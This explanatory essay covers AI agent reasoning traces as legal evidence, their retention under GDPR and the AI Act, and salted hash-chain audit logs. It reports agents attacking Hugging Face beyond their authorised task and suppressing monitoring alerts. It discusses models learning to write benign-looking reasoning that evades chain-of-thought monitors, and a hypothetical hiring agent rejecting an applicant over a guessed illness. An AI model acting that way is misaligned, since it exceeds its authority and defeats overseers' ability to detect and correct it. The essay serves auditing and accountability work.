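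The evidence makes the scorer the most plausible main motive for the group, but using a single label to prove why one particular agent joined would be risky. In court, a human expert would have to defend the labelling method, and the other side would want to read the traces. Published quotations wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning and they had to paraphrase the others.

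### Does the company know what its agent wrote?

Some of the OpenAI agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking the platform, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A company does not, in the ordinary sense, know what is in a log that no employee has read.

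US courts often treat what employees learn at work as their employer's knowledge. Extending that rule to AI agents would be a large step, because an employee can warn a manager and usually has a duty to pass on important information, while the hiring agent wrote entry 6 in a log that nobody was watching. If courts did extend it, every company with a large store of unread traces would be treated as knowing thousands of guesses, many of them wrong.

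The opposite rule would also cause problems, because an employer could hand its decisions to an agent and then deny having any reasons. Novak could argue that the firm let the agent decide, so the agent's reason was the firm's. The firm would answer that intentional discrimination requires a human state of mind, and that it had told the agent to ignore health. Courts have not settled this question. Novak could partly avoid it because federal disability law also restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, whatever the employer intended. A penalty for career gaps might be such a criterion.

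A trace is much better evidence of knowledge when Novak can connect it to a person. For example, a recruiter may have opened entry 6, or an automatic alert may have sent it to a manager. Repeated alerts about health guesses would show that the firm knew of the problem even if nobody had read Novak's log. In some areas of law, deliberately avoiding such information can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to read a large log wouldn't meet that test by itself.

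California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, filed on 16 November 2026, focuses on what the company knew. The introduction to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes no agent's reasoning. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them but can't yet confirm them at first hand. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This suggests that the state sued without the transcripts that METR's investigators had seen.

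Evidence from the logs seems to have reached the complaint indirectly. The complaint's figure of about 700 attacking agents, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), matches the investigators' count. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

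California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires it to prove why the agents attacked. The raw traces might still show how early the agents' behaviour became visible. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble. To prove that the company ignored a sign rather than missed it, the state needs evidence that someone saw it, such as a record of which employees opened which alerts.

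### What would make a trace stronger?

Records outside the agent's log are the most useful check on what it did. For Novak, these could include the mailbox system's record of the draft and the recruitment database's record of her status. If they match the log in content and timing, the firm will find it hard to argue that the agent invented the sequence of events. However, these records can't show whether the suspected illness affected what the agent did.

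Rerunning the agent with changed inputs can show what affected its decision. An expert for either side could expand the reruns that might help explain the decision under the GDPR, testing the hospital email and the career gap separately and together. Another version should replace the email with an equally short request to move the call that mentions a dentist's receptionist job or a delayed train, to check whether any such request counts against an applicant. Everything else, including the memory note and the model's version, should stay the same.

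Suppose the agent invites Novak to interview in 5 of 20 runs with the hospital email and 14 of 20 without it. If the email made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. That would be persuasive evidence that the email affects the agent, whether or not illness appears in any trace. If the agent instead invited Novak 9 times with the email and 10 without it, entry 6 would look much less important, though 20 runs of each kind could miss a small effect.

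An expert who can edit the reasoning trace itself can also test whether its wording affected the outcome. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them to see whether the answer changed. The expert could similarly remove the words about illness from entry 6 and let the agent continue from that point. If the agent no longer drafted a rejection, those words probably mattered. The haulage firm could do this with an open-weight model on its own computers, but not with an encrypted trace from one of the large model companies.

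Reruns show how the agent tends to behave, but they don't quite prove what happened at 09:14 on the day it assessed Novak. They are most useful alongside the original log, because the trace identifies a possible cause and reruns with changed inputs test it. If the supplier has replaced the model by the time of the trial, the firm can argue that the results describe a different system.

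## How can an organisation keep an audit trail without keeping everything?

An organisation can delete most of what its agent wrote and still prove that nobody has altered the rest of the log if it links the entries with hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text. Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. For an agent that makes decisions about people, the best compromise is to keep a detailed event log for as long as the law or a likely claim requires, and to delete the readable reasoning much sooner unless there is a complaint or an alert.

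No court appears to have ruled on such a design for reasoning traces. The closest official guidance concerns deleting personal data from blockchains, so it applies only by analogy.

### Full traces, events only, or full traces for a short time

The argument for keeping full traces is that nobody knows in advance which passage will matter. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed log format that includes reasoning, partly so that auditors can spot mismatches between what an agent wrote and what it did. It is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It recommends keeping records for at least 12 months and cites payment-card industry guidance that logs should, where possible, let auditors check an AI system's "reasoning process". It also warns that the logs may contain personal data and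 that retention periods must take data minimisation into account. Keeping an agent's guess about someone's health for a year is hard to justify under the GDPR.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, take the opposite position and deliberately leave out the chain of thought. Their recorder stores the action the model proposed, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. They argue that reasoning traces vary between models and versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be off limits for logging under a supplier's contract. Structured events are also easier to search. In a simulated incident, a keyword search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured log returned only the relevant one.

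An organisation that keeps only events can't check whether an agent followed some rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of this point. If a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, the log can't show whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. The hiring agent's instruction to ignore health would be such a rule if the agent's log held only events.

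A third policy is to keep full traces for a few weeks or months, and longer only if a specified event occurs. Most faults are discovered soon after a run, and people who feel wronged often complain within a predictable period. The policy fails when a complaint arrives after the traces have been deleted. Managers could also abuse it by reading the traces first and saving only those that help the organisation, so the events that extend retention should be fixed in advance and include complaints, access requests and automatic alerts.

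The right choice depends on the agent. Keeping only the events should usually be enough for an agent that plans lorry routes. A company testing an agent on invented applicants can keep everything. The hiring agent needs the third policy, because its reasoning is the most sensitive part of the log and sometimes the only sign of discrimination.

### Does legal risk encourage companies to hide reasoning?

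Safety researchers also want readable traces, because an automated monitor can use them to detect misbehaviour and block the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, argues that current models must write down intermediate steps to complete sufficiently hard tasks, because the text serves as their working memory. Models often write down their steps on easier tasks too. Models that cheat or follow a malicious instruction have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces.

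Under that argument, companies need to produce readable traces and check them during a run. The argument gives less support for storing traces for years. But investigators need some stored traces after an incident, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Korbak and colleagues warn that this opportunity is fragile. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text without changing its behaviour. They considered recommending that companies show traces to users, but made no recommendation either way. They wrote that showing traces could create pressure to make them "look safe" and to avoid "prosaic legal and reputational risks".

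Lawsuits and access requests could create the same pressure. The haulage firm can't retrain a commercial model, but it can switch off reasoning summaries or choose a supplier whose model writes blander ones. Model companies would then have a commercial reason to train their models to write bland reasoning traces. Those traces would protect the firm in court, but they would be useless to Jana Novak if her suspected illness still influenced the decision. Korbak and colleagues raise this kind of pressure as a possibility but do not measure it.

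Companies also have a legitimate reason to clean up traces. If a model guesses that someone has cancer and nobody stores the guess, it can't leak. Companies can get most of that benefit by filtering the stored copy after the run, which doesn't change the model's reasoning. They should not use the filter's results in training. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training tasks might, over several rounds, favour models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

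*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning traces for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers must find out what dangerous things a model can do without writing any reasoning. A customer choosing a model could ask for both kinds of result, which would give suppliers some reason to keep traces faithful to the model's reasoning.

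### Five ways to limit the stored text, and how each fails

**Redaction before storage** uses a filter to remove sensitive passages before the software saves the trace. Filters often miss reworded information, and the filter can become a new source of leaks. Ahrend and colleagues found during development that their AI judge could repeat its instructions and write long answers that risked further disclosure, so they gave it a strict output format and told it not to repeat anything. Redaction is also irreversible, so if the filter removes "hospital visit" from entry 6, neither Novak nor the firm can recover it.

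**Pseudonyms.** The firm replaces Novak's name with a code and keeps the list matching codes to names elsewhere. This hides her identity from a casual reader, but her employment history may still identify her, even after the firm deletes the list.

An organisation can store an agent's reasoning separately from its times and tool calls, so that engineers can see the times and tool calls but only the data protection officer and the organisation's lawyers can open the reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues split each event this way, into a small record for checking integrity and an encrypted file with the content. The separation achieves little if a monitoring vendor has already received the whole log, or if one administrator can open both stores.

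The firm encrypts everything about Novak with a key it uses for nobody else, and destroys the key when it no longer needs the data. This makes even the encrypted copies in old backups unreadable, provided the backups don't contain the key. In the Flight Recorder, software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting an event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the batch key exists. A court that obtained the batch key could also read every event in the batch. The haulage firm should instead generate a random, independent key for each applicant.

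Some entries concern several people. Entry 8 compares Novak with the shortlisted candidates, so destroying her key would also remove evidence of how the agent treated them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that encrypted personal data are still personal data, and that destroying a key protects people only until someone breaks the encryption. Destroying the key gives no protection if it has already leaked.

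An organisation can have software automatically delete each item on its due date unless someone has placed a legal hold on it. The software must check for holds itself, since an emailed request to pause deletion may reach engineers after the nightly run. The hold must also cover every place the data is stored. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents whose erasure function excludes backups and remote copies, and a hold can miss the same places.

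### A hash chain that survives deletion

Linking records by hashes is an old idea. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it from Haber and Stornetta's timestamping work to the public logs that browsers now use to check website certificates. The version below lets the firm delete an entry's content without breaking the chain.

A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns text of any length into a 256-bit number. A tiny change to the text produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. For each entry i in the log, the software has:

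- the content mᵢ, such as the text of entry 6
- a salt sᵢ, which is a long random number generated for that entry alone
- the metadata eᵢ, such as the entry's position, time and type
- the hash of the previous entry, hᵢ₋₁ (h₀ is a fixed starting value)

The software then calculates two hashes, where ‖ means joining items in a fixed format:

cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ ‖ cᵢ)

The first hash covers the salt and the content. The second, h, covers the metadata, the first hash and the whole earlier chain. The firm stores the content and salt separately, and sends the latest h to someone outside the firm, such as its auditor.

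If an employee cuts "maybe cancer treatment" from entry 6, the altered text will no longer match c₆. Replacing c₆ changes h₆, which changes every later hash. The employee could recalculate those hashes, but h₁₀ would then differ from the auditor's copy.

Suppose the firm lawfully deletes m₆ and s₆. It still has e₆ and c₆, so anyone can recalculate h₆ and the rest of the chain. The chain then proves that an entry existed at that position with that time and type, and that the remaining entries are unchanged. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports a similar working system, which clears encrypted content but leaves its row in the chain. There too, someone could rewrite the whole database undetected unless an outsider holds the latest hash.

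*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, handles deletion less neatly. It hashes each complete record, so deleting a record's content breaks the link to the next one. The draft replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone", which contains the original hash and marks the break as one the checking software should accept. But nobody can then verify the time on the tombstone, because checking the original hash would require the deleted content.

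An organisation needs to keep a copy of its log's hashes outside its own systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log, and a hash chain alone detected nine of the ten changes. It missed tampering with the final event because no later hash covered that event. Adding one hash for each batch of events fixed this. A chain alone also failed to detect a second, internally consistent version of the log. The researchers detected that version only by comparing it with hashes published on a blockchain.

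These protections add little time or storage. The full Flight Recorder added about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Most of the events were simulated. At assumed fees, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A system that also checked each tool call against policy before allowing it took 8.3 milliseconds, according to Nian and colleagues, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

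A haulage firm has no obvious need for a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues justify one mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on anyone to trust. The firm could use a commercial timestamping service or its auditor instead. A log run entirely by the firm would be inadequate because outsiders would still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

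### Why each entry needs a salt

Without a salt, a short text is easy to guess from its hash. Suppose the log contains H("Jana Novak"). An attacker can't run the function backwards but can hash a list of names and look for a match. At a million hashes per second, hashing ten million names would take ten seconds. The agent's decision would be even easier to guess, because the only permitted values are "invite", "reserve list" and "reject". Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* explains that such attacks become easier when the attacker knows what kind of value the hash represents.

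A random 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an attacker can't check a guessed name against the hash without the salt. Each entry needs its own salt. Otherwise, identical texts would have identical hashes, and one leaked salt would let the attacker test guesses against every entry in the log. The firm must also keep each salt secret and delete it when it deletes the content.

Sharif's draft replaces inputs, tool parameters and reasoning with SHA-256 hashes but specifies no salts. It recommends keeping a hash of an entry's full content even after a GDPR erasure request. Nobody is likely to guess a long reasoning trace word for word, but someone could guess a predictable tool call, such as one that sets application 0417 to "reserve list", and check the guess against the hash.

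The EDPB says that unsalted hashes are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain. It treats a salted hash as personal data too, but says that nobody should be able to link the hash to the original text once the salt is deleted, assuming the salt was well chosen and never leaked. Part of this guidance doesn't cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, though the EDPB says the same protective measures could still be useful there.

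The metadata can also identify people. If e₆ contains Novak's application number, the firm can still link the entry to her after deleting the content. The application number belongs in the salted content instead. Even an exact time could be matched with the recruitment database, so the firm should start a new chain each month and eventually delete each old chain in full.

### Entries that nobody wrote

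A valid chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with the example of a log that shows two emails, both properly approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no test that reads only the log can establish that every email had approval. Signatures and hashes don't help, because they protect only what the software recorded.

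*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real software. The researchers made a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its log, omit a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. All 28 false logs passed the hash-chain check. The researchers also found gaps they had not planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, the popular harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, 19 of 28 runs in one set had incomplete logs that looked normal.

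An organisation can detect altered logs by keeping a second record that the agent's software doesn't control. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the log. When they kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. AI models that read only the logs did much worse. Even the best either missed about half of the alterations or often flagged clean logs as altered.

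For the hiring agent, the mail server and the recruitment database can serve as second records. If the log left out the draft rejection in entry 7, the mail server would still have a record of the draft. Neither system records the agent's reasoning, and a ledger like the one in the experiment would create another full copy of entry 6. Zhao advises that the second record contain only the fields needed for the check. The firm can get independent evidence of the agent's actions with little added privacy risk, but it can't do the same for the agent's reasoning.

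Sharif's draft would also expose some gaps by requiring high-risk agents to write one record before changing anything outside the log and another afterwards. A first record without a second would show that something went wrong. If both are missing, a method described by Nian and colleagues can sometimes still identify which of several agents wrote a text, provided the text survives. The method hides statistical signals in the agents' wording, and in one set of tests it attributed 82% to 87% of the words and word fragments correctly.

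### A retention schedule for the hiring agent

Suppose the haulage firm is in Germany and the year is 2028, so the AI Act's logging duties apply to its agent. The firm receives 6,000 applications a year, and the agent runs once for each, creating ten log entries per run. The firm has switched on readable reasoning summaries, which average 8 kilobytes per run. Suppose 5% of runs, or 300 a year, contain a guess about someone's health. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often hiring agents make such guesses.

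A filter scans for sensitive passages at the end of each run and moves those it finds to a sealed store. If it catches 93%, the best result in one of the tests described earlier, it will seal passages from 279 of the 300 runs a year that contain them and miss 21.

| Material | Yearly volume | Who can open it | When the firm deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | 60,000 entries, about 31 MB | Engineers and auditors | 6 months after the final decision |
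| CVs and emails, which the log refers to but doesn't copy | 6,000 applications | Recruiters | 6 months after the final decision |
| Reasoning summaries without the sealed passages | 6,000 runs, about 48 MB | Data protection officer and lawyers | 6 months after the final decision |
| Sealed passages | 279 runs | Two authorised people together | 90 days after the final decision |
| Encrypted reasoning from the model company | 6,000 runs | Nobody at the firm | 90 days after the final decision |
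| Agent's memory | Job criteria only | Recruiters | When the criteria change; notes about people at the end of the run |
| Hash chain | 12 monthly chains | Auditors | When the last entry in the month's chain expires |

The deletion schedule limits how much a thief, a curious employee or an opponent could read. It isn't needed to save storage space, because the event log and the summaries come to less than 80 megabytes a year. If each decision is final on the day of the run, the sealed store will contain passages from about 69 runs at any time. Keeping full traces for a year would leave 300 runs with guesses about health in the log, and keeping them for four years under California's rule would leave 1,200. A Californian employer could still seal and encrypt the passages but shouldn't delete them after 90 days.

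For each action, the event log should record the name and details such as the status the agent set, the mailbox search it ran and the recipient of any email. Zhao points out that another IETF draft omits such details from its seven minimum audit fields. The log should also identify the model and the version of the instructions, so that an expert can later repeat the run. Where the filter has removed something, the log should show only "passage sealed", since a label such as "possible health inference" would itself reveal the guess.

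The 90-day period covers the two months that German law normally allows a rejected applicant to make a claim, plus about a month for the complaint to reach the right person. It is also the hardest part of the schedule to defend. A strict reading of the GDPR's rules on health data would allow no storage before a claim is in prospect, while a broad reading of the AI Act would require six months. The firm should record why it chose a period in between.

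Complaints won't reveal every problem, so the data protection officer should also read a random 2% of runs, or 120 a year, before the sealed passages expire. If the officer finds repeated guesses about health, the firm has to investigate and can no longer say it didn't know about them.

### Novak asks the firm to erase her data

The firm rejects Novak 60 days after the screening, and she asks for erasure on day 100. Without that request, the firm would keep her sealed passage until day 150. Before erasing anything, the firm should tell her what it holds, in case she would rather have it restricted.

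If Novak still wants the passage deleted, the software should record her request in the chain before it deletes anything. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* follows this order and cancels the deletion if it can't write the record, so no data are deleted without a record of why. The entry should refer to Novak by a code and expire with the rest of that month's chain. The firm then destroys the key to her sealed passage, deletes the passage and its salt, and asks its vendors to delete their copies. It keeps the event log, which the AI Act still requires, and tells her so.

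The chain still verifies, but the words of entry 6 are lost. If Novak later produces a printout of the entry, nobody can check it against c₆ without the salt. Anyone who gets a copy of an entry through an access request should therefore ask for its salt as well.

### A regulator asks about career gaps

An equality body suspects that the agent penalises applicants with career gaps. On day 200, it asks the market surveillance authority to obtain the logs for the previous six months, which cover about 3,000 runs. The firm can supply the event logs, the reasoning summaries without the sealed passages, and the daily hashes held by its auditor. It can also provide the keys for these runs without exposing the others.

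The authority also needs the CVs, because the event log doesn't record who had a career gap. If the firm had deleted them a month after each decision, even a complete log wouldn't have been enough to answer the question. Under the schedule, the firm therefore keeps both for the same period.

Next, the authority should compare the log with the recruitment database. If the database contains 3,000 status changes and the log only 2,988, the firm has to explain the twelve missing decisions, even if the chain is valid.

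The older sealed passages are gone. The authority might find that applicants with gaps did worse, but for up to about half of the period it couldn't read the agent's reasoning to see whether it had guessed that they were ill. It could rerun a sample of applications with the gaps removed, if the same model is still available.

### Novak's lawyer writes to the firm

Suppose instead that Novak makes no erasure request, and her lawyer's letter arrives on day 100. The firm places a hold on her key, the sealed passage, its salt, her CV and emails, and the encrypted reasoning. It should also hold the records of the other applicants for the payroll job, since their treatment may show whether the agent's stated reason was true. It should not extend the hold to all 6,000 applicants unless she alleges a wider pattern.

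Entry 6 survives in this case, but some evidence is already gone. The model company may have deleted its raw trace on day 30, and the note about the payroll manager's colleagues disappeared when the run ended. Sealed passages about applicants the firm rejected more than 90 days earlier are also gone, which would weaken any claim about a pattern.

If the letter arrives on day 170, the sealed passage has been gone for 20 days. The event log still shows that the agent saved a rejection and deleted it eleven seconds later, and that the filter sealed a passage just before the draft. Novak would have to rely on that sequence, the other applicants' results and reruns of the agent.

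Someone should also review the hold every few months and record the decision to keep or lift it. Otherwise, references to Novak's suspected illness could remain in the sealed store for years after the case closes.
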